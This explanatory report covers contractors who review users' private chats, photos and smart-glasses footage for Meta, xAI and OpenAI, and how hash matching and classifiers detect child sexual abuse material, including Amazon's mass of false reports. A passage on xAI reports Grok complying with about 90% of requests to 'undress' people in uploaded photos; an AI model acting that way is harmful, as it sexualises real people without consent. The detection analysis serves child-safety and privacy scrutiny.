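In August 2025 Business Insider published interviews with four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta AI, the assistant built into Facebook, Instagram and other Meta products. They had found the work through Outlier and Alignerr, two companies that supply people to train AI. According to the workers, as summarised in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025), users talked to the chatbot as they would to a friend or romantic partner, and some sent it selfies and explicit photographs.

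The workers also saw names, phone numbers and email addresses. Users had typed some of this into the chat, but according to Shibu (2025), in *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*, Meta itself had placed some of it beside the chat histories. One worker, who reviewed thousands of chats a week, saw personal information in more than half of them. Workers who had done similar tasks for other technology companies thought that personal data was more common in Meta's tasks.

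That estimate of more than half is one person's impression of the chats they were assigned. It covers all personal information, including names and hobbies, so it can't tell us how many chats held explicit pictures. Some of the projects involved tailoring answers to individual users, and for those Meta deliberately supplied user details. A reviewer on such a project would see personal data far more often than someone reading a random sample of Meta AI chats.

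In its reply, Meta did not dispute that contractors saw such material, and it announced no change. A spokesperson told Smith that the company limits the personal information contractors see, has rules for handling what they come across, and allows access to some personal information for personalisation work.

Such rules may come too late for the explicit photographs, because a nude selfie could be lawful, NCII or CSAM, and a reviewer has already seen it by the time they wonder which.

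People were reviewing users' private material before chatbots existed. Smith recalls reports from 2019 that Apple's contractors heard sensitive Siri recordings, that Amazon's staff transcribed clips from Alexa, and that Microsoft's contractors heard children's voices when Xbox consoles began recording by accident. Most of those clips were short, whereas a chatbot stores whole conversations, often with photographs attached.

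### Sexual material in xAI's review work

Business Insider (2025) reported in September that workers who helped train Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had come across sexually explicit material, including AI-generated CSAM. According to Republic World's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy*, Business Insider interviewed more than 30 current and former workers, and 12 of them described explicit material. Unlike most of its competitors, xAI designed Grok to be provocative, with a "sexy" mode and a "spicy" setting for images and video.

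Retellings of the article differ on what the 12 workers saw involving children. Republic World mentions requests to generate CSAM. Tangermann, in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*, writes that workers often encountered images, videos and audio files related to CSAM. The difference matters because a typed request is not CSAM under American federal law, while a realistic image that Grok produced in response could well be. Tangermann also reports that, according to NCMEC, xAI had filed no reports for 2024, though OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported AI-generated CSAM. The interviews took place the following year, so this doesn't show that xAI ignored what these workers found.

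Twelve out of 30 can't be treated as a rate either, because journalists choose whom to approach and people with something upsetting to tell may be more willing to talk. Still, so many separate accounts make it very likely that explicit material was a regular part of the work. They are weaker evidence of how much of that material involved children, which could be determined only by examining the files.

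Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’* describes an effort in which staff listened to users' explicit conversations and transcribed them to improve Grok's answers. One former employee called the work "basically audio porn" and another compared it to eavesdropping. Several workers told Business Insider that users plainly didn't realise anyone was listening.

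*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post report by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin from early 2026, independently supports much of this. It describes a stream of sexual audio that reached the team while it was training Grok to hold such conversations, including lewd exchanges between people in Tesla cars and the cars' chatbot. An employee who worked on audio recognition said the team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations, some of which depicted sexual violence. Among the public accounts of review work, this is the most direct evidence that intimate conversations were used for training as well as checked by staff.

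xAI had once told reviewers on several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material so that the chatbot would not learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025, two people told the Post, the company had changed that rule. Someone who worked on Grok's image generator said they had permission to label AI-made nudes of people. They also often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. If so, photographs that users uploaded of other people were passing through the review work, and few of the people in them are likely to have known.

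Musk and xAI did not respond to the Post's questions. The companies made changes only in January 2026, when Grok's sexualised pictures of real women caused a public scandal. X, Musk's social network, announced that it would block sexualised edits of pictures of real people where they are illegal. xAI began hiring for its safety team, which had consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. California's attorney general, the British communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations into the pictures Grok made and the features that allowed them, but not into what reviewers saw or heard.

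### Smart-glasses footage labelled in Kenya

Meta's smart glasses have a camera and microphones so the wearer can ask Meta AI about whatever is in view. In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation with the Kenyan journalist Naipanoi Lepapa into what happens to the recordings. Workers at Sama, a Kenyan company that labelled footage to train Meta's AI, said they had watched people undress, use the toilet and have sex. They also reported seeing bank cards and financial documents.

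*Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses* (Gioino, 2026) quotes a worker who told newspapers, "We see everything, from living rooms to naked bodies." One pair of glasses, left on a bedside table, had filmed the owner's partner without consent. Another worker thought the people in some videos could not have known the camera was running.

This is user content, though nobody typed it into a chat. Gioino reports that it came from people who had opted to share data for AI training. But a person can agree to that while thinking of questions about landmarks, and later forget having agreed. A partner recorded in the bedroom never agreed. Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer whom Gioino interviewed, thought bystanders were the people most at risk, because privacy law mainly protects the device's owner.

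When the investigation came out, a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the company sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with Meta AI, as its privacy policy states, and said that it filters the data first to protect privacy. The workers' accounts suggest that the filter missed a good deal. Hong (2026), in *‘Feeding the beast’*, notes that some reported seeing identifiable faces, although Meta said it took steps to anonymise footage. The accounts don't show how often the filter failed, because workers saw only what had passed it.

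Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months after the investigation appeared, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026), which cites the BBC. The timing alone doesn't prove that Meta ended the contract because of the workers' disclosures. If other contractors took over the labelling, the change did not give wearers more privacy.

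The investigation also led to a class action. Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu filed it on 4 March 2026 in a federal court in California against Meta and Luxottica of America, which makes the glasses. They argue that Meta advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy, controlled by you" without disclosing that people in Kenya might watch the recordings. Hall thought Meta's liability was uncertain, because Meta says in its terms that its review of conversations with the AI can be "automated or manual".

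An amended complaint of 31 August added people who had never bought or worn the glasses but had appeared in recordings. It argues that even a bystander who notices the camera and agrees to be filmed has not agreed to let strangers overseas inspect the footage. Meta told Hong that it disagrees with the allegations and will fight them, and that many other companies review data in the same way. The court has not ruled on whether the claims are true.

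### Sama's earlier work for OpenAI

Sama had handled disturbing material for an AI company before. In January 2023 Time reported that OpenAI had hired the firm in 2021 to label text, including graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse, so that software could learn to detect such content. In early 2022 Sama also began collecting images for OpenAI. Time saw a billing document for a sample of 1,400 images, some of which carried OpenAI's internal label for child sexual abuse.

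OpenAI told Time that it had never wanted images in that category and blamed a miscommunication. It also said its staff had not opened the files, so it couldn't confirm what they showed. Sama said OpenAI had mentioned illegal categories only after the work had begun. Sama ended all its work for OpenAI about eight months early.

The document is good evidence of how Sama labelled the pictures, but weaker evidence of what was in them. None of this material came from ChatGPT's users, because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022. Suspected CSAM can also get into AI work when a contractor collects it for a safety project, as happened here.

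### What the work does to reviewers

The evidence of effects on reviewers comes from interviews, so the effects are easier to describe than to measure. One former xAI worker told Business Insider that they had quit over the amount of upsetting material, and another said that it "actually made me sick". Four Sama employees told Time that labelling text for OpenAI had scarred them mentally. Text alone was enough to harm them, so a company can't protect its reviewers by hiding only the images.

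These accounts fit the warning from Kale and colleagues that exposure to CSAM can cause lasting trauma. They don't show how many reviewers are traumatized, or whether harm grows with hours of exposure. Finding out would take a study that followed reviewers over time, including those who never talk to a journalist.

xAI warned its staff in writing. The waiver that the Post obtained asked them to accept material that "may be disturbing, traumatising, and/or cause you psychological stress". Managers also had to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit content. A warning lets people refuse, which is worth something, though less to a person who already has the job and needs the wage. It doesn't reduce what they see, and none of the wording that the Post quotes mentions child abuse.

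The four workers told Time that Sama's counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful because of the pressure to get through more text. Sama said that licensed therapists were available to everyone, individually and in groups. Both accounts could be true if therapists were available but the workers had no time to see them.

Software can spare people from viewing some of this material. Thiel's team and LAION both used hashes to deal with known abuse images, so nobody on either team had to look at one. The Canadian Centre's staff did look, but they are specialists with legal authority and established ways of reporting what they find. Purdue's forensic researchers have law-enforcement status and work in a locked, monitored room inside a police facility, 404 Media reported. An ordinary contractor who rates chatbot answers may have none of these safeguards and may come across such material without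 warning.

Hashes can't do much for that contractor, though, because most of what the Meta, xAI and Sama workers described, such as bedroom videos and voice recordings from cars, was new and so wasn't on any hash list. The simplest protection is a rule that lets reviewers skip such material, which xAI had and then dropped. Skipping also keeps intimate conversations out of the training data, but that conflicts with the goals of a company that wants its chatbot to get better at sexual conversation. Skipping is a poor way to handle suspected CSAM, which somebody still has to report.

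## How does matching against known images work, and where does it fail?

Companies use hash matching on pictures people upload and on web data they collect for training. The published tests use ordinary photographs. The fullest account of hash matching on AI training data comes from Amazon and covers pictures from the public web, not chats.

### From a picture to a fingerprint

The simplest fingerprint is an exact hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from every byte of a file. MD5, a common method, always produces 32 characters, whatever the file's size. In *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing*, Farid computed the MD5 hash of that title twice, once with a capital A at the start and once with a lowercase one, and the two results look unrelated. Because similar files don't get similar hashes, a program can only check whether two hashes are identical. This makes false alarms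 extremely rare, but a photograph no longer matches once a messaging app has saved it again at lower quality.

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint based on what a picture looks like. A matching program shrinks the picture to a small standard size and usually discards the colour. It then divides the picture into blocks and records a few numbers about each block. These numbers form the fingerprint. The program measures the distance between this fingerprint and each one on the list of known images, and flags the picture if any distance falls below a chosen threshold.

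Suppose a fingerprint has only four numbers, and a listed image's are 120, 40, 200 and 90. A copy compressed by someone's phone has the fingerprint 121, 42, 198 and 90. The differences are 1, 2, 2 and 0. The usual way to combine them is to square each one, add the squares and take the square root, which gives a distance of 3. An unrelated holiday photograph with the fingerprint 60, 150, 80 and 200 is about 205 away from the listed image. Any threshold between 3 and 205 would separate the copy from the photograph.

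Farid, who helped create the widely used PhotoDNA system, shows that recording each block's average colour works badly, because two landscapes with blue sky above green hills would produce similar values and a slight tint would change every value. Recording the edges, where light areas meet dark ones, works better.

PhotoDNA makes a fingerprint of an image from the edges in it. Microsoft led its development and began using it on its search engine and storage service in 2009. Facebook adopted it in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016. Microsoft has never published the full method, but *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs the likely steps from public information. The program turns the image grey, shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels and covers it with 36 overlapping squares. It records four numbers about the edges in each square, so the fingerprint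 is 144 numbers between 0 and 255.

PDQ, which Facebook built and later released publicly, reduces a picture to a fingerprint, or hash, of 256 ones and zeros. Each digit records whether one component of the picture's pattern of light and dark is above or below the middle value. Unrelated pictures differ in about 128 digits, as two series of 256 coin tosses would, and PDQ's designers treat a difference of 30 or fewer as a confident match. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) presents shared hashes as a way for companies and non-profits to help each other find the same material.

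Video matching works in much the same way, using individual frames. A three-minute clip can have 5,400 frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a program can fingerprint one frame a second and compare 180. It flags the clip if enough of them match.

### Who compiles the lists, and who may use them

A hash is useful only if someone has confirmed what the original showed. In the United States, NCMEC does most of this work. Its analysts look at an image or video at least three times before adding its hash to the list that NCMEC shares with technology companies. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the list held more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025, and 78 companies had chosen to use it. More than 2,000 companies had registered to file reports with NCMEC, and just over 300 filed any that year. Some companies get hashes elsewhere, such as from the Internet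 Watch Foundation or a commercial tool, so the 78 don't include every company that scans.

NCMEC also runs Take It Down, a service for people who fear that someone may share explicit pictures taken of them before they were 18. The service assigns a hash to each picture, and NCMEC passes the hashes to participating platforms. In 2025 the service received more than 130,000 submissions covering over 273,000 images and videos. It is one of the few ways a picture can get onto a hash list before an analyst or the police find it. Adults can't use it for nude pictures taken when they were 18 or older, such as those held by a former partner.

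Companies can share fingerprints because they are hard to turn back into pictures, though perhaps not as hard as people once assumed. Steinebach mentions experiments that rebuilt images from PhotoDNA fingerprints, but it is unclear how much of each result came from the fingerprint and how much from the pictures used to train the rebuilding software. This is a good reason to treat lists of fingerprints as sensitive.

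Matching also requires trusting whoever maintains the lists. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, notes in its technical report *Perceptual hashing technology* that outsiders may find it difficult to scrutinise the databases. Most people cannot lawfully look at the images behind the hashes, so they can't check whether every entry belongs there. Steinebach adds that the software will match any kind of picture, so whoever controls the list could use the same system to look for something else. NCMEC's three reviews reduce the risk of honest mistakes, but they can't rule out that kind of change in purpose.

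### What happens when the threshold moves

Steinebach knows of no official PhotoDNA threshold. Each user has to pick one, and every choice has a cost. Take an invented collection of 10,000 pictures that contains 20 altered copies of listed abuse images and 9,980 innocent pictures:

| Threshold | Altered copies caught | Innocent pictures flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 100% | 60% |
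| 20 | 17 | 3 | 85% | 85% |
| 30 | 19 | 40 | 32% | 95% |
| 40 | 20 | 600 | 3% | 100% |

Loosening the threshold from 10 to 20 catches five more copies and adds three false alarms, which most people would accept. Loosening it from 30 to 40 catches one more copy and flags another 560 innocent pictures.

The size of the collection matters as much as the threshold. If the threshold stays at 20 but the same 20 copies are hidden among ten million pictures, the program still catches 17 of them and still wrongly flags about three innocent pictures in 10,000. That now comes to roughly 3,000 false alarms, so precision drops from 85% to under 1%. Farid makes the same point about social networks, where even one false match in 10,000 would be untenable. At a billion uploads a day, that rate would produce 100,000 false alarms.

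Steinebach tested PhotoDNA on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, which ought to be easy to confuse, and on copies of them at lower quality and in other sizes. At a threshold of 50, PhotoDNA recognised fewer than half of these copies. It recognised about 90% at 100 and nearly 99% at 150. Different photographs didn't match each other until the threshold reached 225, where 0.3% of them did. At 500, at least 19% did. Some other ordinary edits changed the fingerprint more, so catching those copies requires a higher threshold, which produces more false matches.

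He then compared 600 photographs with the rest of a set of 160,000 everyday pictures. The closest pair were colour and black-and-white versions of the same photograph, which is a correct match. The next closest pair seemed to come from the same series, taken moments apart. So a false match can link related photographs, and a loose threshold might even find an unlisted abuse image taken just after a listed one.

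Steinebach considers a threshold between 150 and 175 a good compromise, but warns that checking billions of pictures may require a stricter one. He also cites a claim from NCMEC that PhotoDNA wrongly matches fewer than one picture in a trillion, and suspects that this figure combines testing with mathematical assumptions. Such a figure is hard to interpret without the threshold at which it holds.

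### Amazon's million reports

Amazon trains its own AI models partly on data from the public web, and checks that data against known abuse images before training. Amazon (2026) described the results in a letter to Charles Grassley, chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. In 2025 its software flagged 1,098,047 items as possible CSAM, all of which Amazon removed from the data and reported to NCMEC. Amazon's staff later reviewed the items and confirmed 4,376, about one in 251, and the company retracted the rest of the reports.

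That is a precision of 0.4%, far worse than the loosest setting in the invented table. The software may still have been good at telling pictures apart. Amazon has said that it scanned "billions" of items. If that means at least two billion, the software wrongly flagged at most about one innocent item in 1,800. Abuse images were so rare in the data that even this small error rate produced about 250 false alarms for every real find.

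Amazon deliberately chose a threshold that made things worse. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg that Amazon used an "over-inclusive threshold" that yielded many false positives, according to Bloomberg's investigation in The Star, *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*. Amazon's letter to Grassley does not name the kind of fingerprint or give the threshold, so outsiders can't work out how many of the 4,376 a stricter setting would have caught.

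Amazon has a reasonable case for being cautious. It loses almost nothing by dropping an innocent picture from a collection of billions, but if it misses an abuse image, a model may learn from it and the company keeps a record of a child's abuse. The legal duty to report also makes reporting too much feel safer than reporting too little. Amazon told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that when it set up a separate reporting channel in 2024, it warned NCMEC that the reports would lack the information needed to act on them. The channel was separate so that these reports would not get mixed up with Amazon's others.

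NCMEC told Senator Grassley that it could not act on any of Amazon's 1.1 million reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). An ordinary report about an upload identifies an account, and often a location, which the police can follow up. A picture from the public web has no such account attached, so the most useful detail would be the web address where Amazon found it. NCMEC can use an address to ask the company hosting the picture to take it down. It sent more than 172,000 such notices in 2025, and the material came down in 2.6 days on average. Amazon's reports had no addresses. NCMEC also said that an Amazon representative had described systems "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user.

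In January 2026 Amazon said it lacked the data for an actionable report because of how it had obtained the material. By April it had given NCMEC web addresses, "where available", for the confirmed images. It may have had to go back to the original collections to find them, but at least some of the missing information was recoverable. A picture that Amazon flagged in early 2025 may therefore have stayed online a year longer than necessary.

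Amazon's argument for caution supports deleting everything the software flagged, but not reporting all of it, because wrong reports take up the time of people who are looking for children in danger, while wrong deletions affect nobody. Amazon could have deleted every picture that matched at the loose threshold and reported only those that a stricter threshold or a person confirmed. It already did something similar with Amazon Photos, its picture-storage service, where people verify the hash matches. That service reported 21,437 images from 3,069 accounts in 2025. Checking the web data before reporting would have meant asking staff to look through a million flagged pictures, which is expensive and, given what some of them show, harmful. But Amazon ended up doing that review anyway, after NCMEC had received the reports.

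The figure of 4,376 comes from Amazon. NCMEC could not have checked it from the original reports, which did not include the pictures or even their hashes.

### How the reports became a flood of AI images

Before the false alarms became public, people had already mistaken the reports for evidence of a surge in AI-generated images. In July 2025 the New York Times reported, under the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet", that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. About 380,000 of the 485,000 came from Amazon, and none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images.

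The confusion began with NCMEC's reporting form, which has a single box marked "Generative AI". Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had interviewed NCMEC and AI companies about such reports, wrote in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that companies tick the box when a user makes a new abuse image with AI, types a request for one, or uploads a known image with a prompt. They also tick it when a scan finds a known image in training data. Unless the company adds an explanation, the reports look the same.

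The newspaper's correction a day later described the total as a mixture of AI-generated material and attempts to create it, which still left out what Amazon had done. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* reports that the press release for a Senate bill on keeping CSAM out of AI models cited the newspaper's article as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate. The misunderstanding lasted until Bloomberg published its investigation in late January 2026.

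Pfefferkorn blamed both organisations. Amazon could have explained its reports in two or three sentences in the form's free-text box, and it should not have sent reports it knew to be mostly useless. NCMEC designs the form and had known for at least a year that companies used the box in different ways, yet it published the total without saying what the reports contained. Amazon's AI reports had also risen from about 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day. Pfefferkorn wondered whether NCMEC had ever asked why, and if it had, why Amazon told two journalists what it would not tell NCMEC. The two organisations already had ties, since Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board.

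NCMEC promptly replied that it was at an early stage of a project, expected to take several years, to make the reporting system more detailed. But it noted that companies decide what to enter, so a better form would not help if they left it blank. It also said it had learned of the false alarms only the week before. Both points are fair, but neither explains why NCMEC let the public misread the total for six months.

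The first corrections, Pfefferkorn's letter and the Techdirt article, mistakenly treated Amazon's reports as matches with known pictures of real victims, which would have meant hundreds of thousands of abuse images in one company's training data. Pfefferkorn added a note about false positives the next day, and in April Amazon's own review showed that nearly all of the matches were wrong.

Pfefferkorn also drew some comfort from the episode, concluding that reports of AI-generated CSAM were rare. This relied partly on Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline and had told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in "really, really small volumes". NCMEC's later figures make that hard to accept. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) counts 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025. Without Amazon's, they include:

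- more than 145,000 about people using AI tools to alter CSAM files without typing a prompt
- more than 30,000 about people who uploaded an image and typed a prompt to try to make CSAM
- more than 12,000 about CSAM that companies found in training data
- more than 7,000 about people making or possessing AI-generated CSAM
- more than 3,000 about other uses, such as grooming through chat
- more than 133,000 that lacked the information needed to classify them

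McNulty may have meant only reports from other companies' training data, since those were the subject of the Bloomberg article. Either way, the problem is smaller than it seemed in July but larger than it seemed in January. Most of the remaining reports concern things people did with AI tools, so they are more relevant to uploads than Amazon's web scan is. But they are reports, not confirmed images, and they cover many kinds of AI tools besides chatbots.

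### What Amazon changed in 2026

Amazon now has people check matches from the public web before it reports them. Its reports include the web address, the file name, the file itself and some context, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon also says it has added filters that substantially reduce false alarms, though it has not published a new precision figure.

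The committee credits Grassley's inquiry, which began in April, for the improvement in Amazon's reports, and an August letter from NCMEC supports this. But NCMEC's annual report had already noted that Amazon's reports were better in the early months of 2026, so the bad publicity in January may also have contributed.

The new process addresses the complaint about useless reports, but it also exposes staff to more of these pictures, which hash matching was supposed to prevent. Better filters would reduce that exposure.

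### What a clean result leaves out

Matching misses new pictures, whether photographed or AI-generated. It is very useful for older material, because the same pictures circulate for years. NCMEC has received images of one child's abuse more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Of the 29.4 million images that companies sent it in 2025, only 13.9 million were distinct. Software that recognises the repeats lets analysts skip them and look at newer pictures, where a child may still be in danger.

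Matching is almost useless for text. An exact hash could find a word-for-word copy of a known document, but nobody has a list of the things people type into chatbots, and users describe abuse in different words each time. The fingerprint of a photograph also contains no information about the conversation around it. Since most of what a chatbot receives is text, a provider that relies on matching alone leaves most of its data unchecked.

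Even for pictures, a scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that a dataset is clean. Suppose a dataset holds 100 abuse images, 30 of them on the company's hash list, and the software catches 29. If the company deletes those and scans again with the same software and list, it will find nothing, even though 71 abuse images remain. The result also depends heavily on the choice of list, as the search of LAION-5B showed. Ofcom warns that people can deliberately interfere with matching to hide illegal pictures or make harmless ones look illegal.

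This makes it hard to compare companies. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had scanned their training data, found possible CSAM and reported it. Meta said it scans but would not say whether it had found anything. Anthropic also scans, and said it had never reported any CSAM from its training data. Its data might be cleaner, its threshold might be stricter, or it might collect fewer pictures. Amazon's total is no better as a guide, because it was huge mostly as a result of a loose threshold. To interpret any of these results, an outsider would need to know how many pictures the company scanned, which list and threshold it used, and how many matches a person confirmed. Amazon has published the number of confirmed matches and a vague total, which is more than the other four told Bloomberg.

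A false match also does more harm when the picture comes from a user. If Amazon wrongly flags a picture from the web, its training data loses one item, but if a provider wrongly flags a photograph sent to a chatbot, a stranger may open it, and the user could be reported to NCMEC if nobody checks the match. A threshold that suits web data is therefore too loose for uploads unless a person confirms each match.

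## Can software recognise new abuse images and abusive text?

Classifiers can find abuse images that nobody has catalogued, and OpenAI and Anthropic both run them on what users upload. The classifiers also flag innocent pictures, and these false alarms can far outnumber the real finds, as they did in Amazon's scan of web data. The published accuracy figures come from messaging services, web pictures and the makers of the tools, not from chatbots.

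### How a picture or a message gets a score

An image classifier scores how closely a picture resembles the abuse images it learned from. The provider picks a threshold, as with hash matching, and flags every picture that scores above it. But a high score doesn't identify a particular known picture, so a reviewer has to judge the upload without one to compare it with.

Developers build these models in two main ways. Some train them directly on confirmed abuse images alongside innocent ones. According to Thorn's *Introducing Safer Predict* (2025), its image and video models learn from confirmed CSAM that NCMEC and other partners provide. Others combine two judgements: whether the picture is sexual, and whether anyone in it looks like a child. More developers can use this second method, because they can lawfully collect adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children. Thorn argues that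 adult pornography "differs drastically" from CSAM, so a tool trained on it will learn the wrong patterns. Thorn sells models of the first kind, but its argument is sensible. The second method could wrongly flag an innocent family beach photograph, for example, because it shows a child and a lot of bare skin.

*Detecting sexually explicit content* (Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut, 2024) compared three ways of making the first judgement. One model analysed the whole image, another used software that first located the people in it, and a third searched for private body parts. The researchers, from the Polish research institute NASK, tested all three on images from an online tool for reporting illegal content, which few others could do.

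The classifier for text is a language model trained on labelled messages. Thorn's classifier gives each message a score and labels such as sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) or grooming (winning a child's trust in order to abuse them). Other systems rate a whole conversation on several characteristics and combine the ratings into one probability.

Google offers a classifier to other organisations through its Content Safety API, which returns a priority for review, not a decision about the content. Google tells partners in *Better prioritization* that they must review the content themselves before acting on it. Hive, which sells content-moderation software, has offered Thorn's classifier to its own customers since 2024.

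### What the accuracy figures measure

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), which covers messaging and email services, cites Thorn's statement that its classifier can reach 99% precision. The Commission wrongly adds that this means a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Precision is the share of flagged files that are flagged correctly, so it does not by itself determine the false alarm rate, which is the share of innocent files that the tool flags.

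The two figures can both be true only where illegal files are common. Suppose a test collection has 900 files, 100 of them illegal. The tool finds 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 800, or about one file, so its precision is close to 99%. If only one file in 100,000 were illegal, a tool with the same error rates would have a precision below 1%.

A recall of 80% is realistic, since Thorn's classifier missed 20% of CSAM at its high-precision setting in tests cited by the European Commission (*EU backed surveillance software for detecting child abuse has serious flaws*, 2024).

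Yubo, a social app, reports that in 2024 its moderators took no action on 13% of the cases its software flagged as new CSAM or grooming, down from 20% in 2023. This means the software's precision was about 87% in 2024, but its recall is unknown because nobody counts the cases it didn't flag. Google's hash matching was much more precise, with reviewers rejecting only 10 of the 1,834 items it flagged in the EU in 2024. These figures fit the conclusion of the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) that tools for new material and grooming are substantially less accurate than tools for known images.

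The Commission also cites research in which software detected grooming with 92% accuracy. Accuracy here means the share of all judgements that are correct, which is a poor measure of how well software detects rare events. If one message in 100,000 is grooming, software that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate.

Independent researchers have measured part of the task, which is telling whether a picture shows a child at all. Cretu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested this on ordinary web pictures, none of them chosen for sexual content. Their best methods did as follows:

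| Method and test pictures | Children found (recall) | Childless pictures wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model, captioned web pictures | 88% | 11% | 62% |
| Image model plus captions, same pictures | 94% | 35% | 35% |
| Amazon Rekognition, pictures of faces | 86% | 7% | 62% |
| Amazon Rekognition plus a language model reading captions, same pictures | 92% | 13% | 49% |

Software that read the captions found more children but raised many more false alarms. These false alarm rates are far too high for scanning uploads with child detection alone. A tool that also required the picture to be sexual would raise fewer false alarms, but it would still miss any abuse image in which it failed to recognise the child.

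### One hundred million uploads

If a provider received 100 million uploads, 1,000 of them illegal, a classifier that caught 90% of illegal files and wrongly flagged 0.1% of legal ones would flag 900 illegal files and about 100,000 legal ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged files would be illegal.

Now the provider adds human review. Suppose reviewers spend 30 seconds on each flag, recognise 95% of the illegal files and wrongly confirm one innocent file in 200. They need about 840 hours, or 21 weeks of full-time work for one person. They confirm 855 illegal files and 500 innocent ones. The provider could instead use a stricter threshold that finds only 600 illegal files but wrongly flags just 1,000:

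| System | Illegal files | Innocent files | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold, no review | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% | 90% |
| Loose threshold, then review | 855 | 500 | 63% | 86% |
| Strict threshold, no review | 600 | 1,000 | 38% | 60% |
| Strict threshold, then review | 570 | 5 | 99% | 57% |

When staff review the flagged images at both thresholds, the loose one catches 285 more abuse images, any of which might show a child in danger now. Staff also work more than 800 extra hours, open 99,000 more innocent pictures and include 495 more of them in reports. A classifier that looks for nudity and children will pick out medical photographs, bath-time photographs and private pictures of young adults, so the pictures that staff open would not be a random sample of uploads.

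Two reviewers would probably make some of the same mistakes, because a photograph that misleads one person is likely to mislead the next. A second reviewer would cut the 500 wrong confirmations to two or three only if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated.

Real services seem to use stricter settings than 0.1%. Thorn's *Today, the internet is Safer* (2026) reports that customers ran 415.4 billion files through its software in 2025 and that its classifiers flagged about 3.84 million as possible new CSAM. If the classifiers checked every file, they flagged about one in 108,000, so the false alarm rate can't have been higher than that. Some customers may have used only hash matching, in which case the classifiers checked fewer files and flagged a larger share of them. Thorn doesn't say how many of the flags were right or how much the classifiers missed.

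Illegal files may also be rarer than in the example. Microsoft told the Commission that it identified 0.00027% of the items it processed as CSAM, or about one in 370,000. This counts only what its tools found, so the real share is somewhat higher. If one in 370,000 files were illegal, about one in 400 of the loose classifier's flags would be correct.

According to Ars Technica's *Child safety org launches AI model* (2024), Hive's chief executive, Kevin Guo, said platforms would have no interest in a tool whose flags were wrong 99% of the time. He described extensive testing to reduce errors but would not share the figures.

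### What the labs check

OpenAI compares uploads with known abuse images and uses Thorn's classifier to find new ones, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). It also checks prompts for abuse with its own models, including classifiers that consider context. Its specialists look at a chat only after a classifier flags it. When users upload or request CSAM, OpenAI reports it to NCMEC and bans their accounts. In a letter to the US Senate, OpenAI said it also checks image uploads against hashes from NCMEC's Take It Down service, though some customers can get an exemption.

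The most useful published evidence about chatbot uploads comes from Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), which counts 15,079 reports to NCMEC between January and June 2026. Hash matching accounted for 12,614 of them and a classifier for new CSAM for 2,018, or about 13%. In 2025 Anthropic had only hash matching and was still looking for adequate tools for new material. The classifier has therefore added reports that matching would have missed. Anthropic doesn't publish how many uploads the classifier flagged to produce those reports, so outsiders can't calculate its precision.

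Google uses classifiers to look for new CSAM across its platforms, and specialist reviewers confirm the findings, according to Google's *What is CSAM?*, though that description isn't specific to Gemini. When business customers use Anthropic's chatbot Claude through Google's cloud service, a Google classifier screens requests that include images for suspected CSAM, separately from Anthropic's own filters, according to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. Runway, which makes image and video generators, uses hashes and a classifier to scan everything users provide. Its staff review every flag, and Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* gives a total of 516 reports for 2025.

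A smaller company that builds an app on one of these models has to arrange some of the detection itself. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* recommends Thorn's and Google's classifiers and warns that OpenAI's general moderation tool is no substitute for them. That tool's category for sexual content involving minors works only on text.

### Ages near 18 and AI-generated pictures

A classifier can only estimate a person's age from a picture. Suppose its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. If the provider flags anyone whose estimated age is under 18, it misses more than a third of 17-year-olds. If it raises the cut-off to 23, it catches nearly all of them but also flags about 84% of 20-year-olds. Lawful nude pictures that young adults send to a chatbot are therefore the ones reviewers are most likely to open by mistake.

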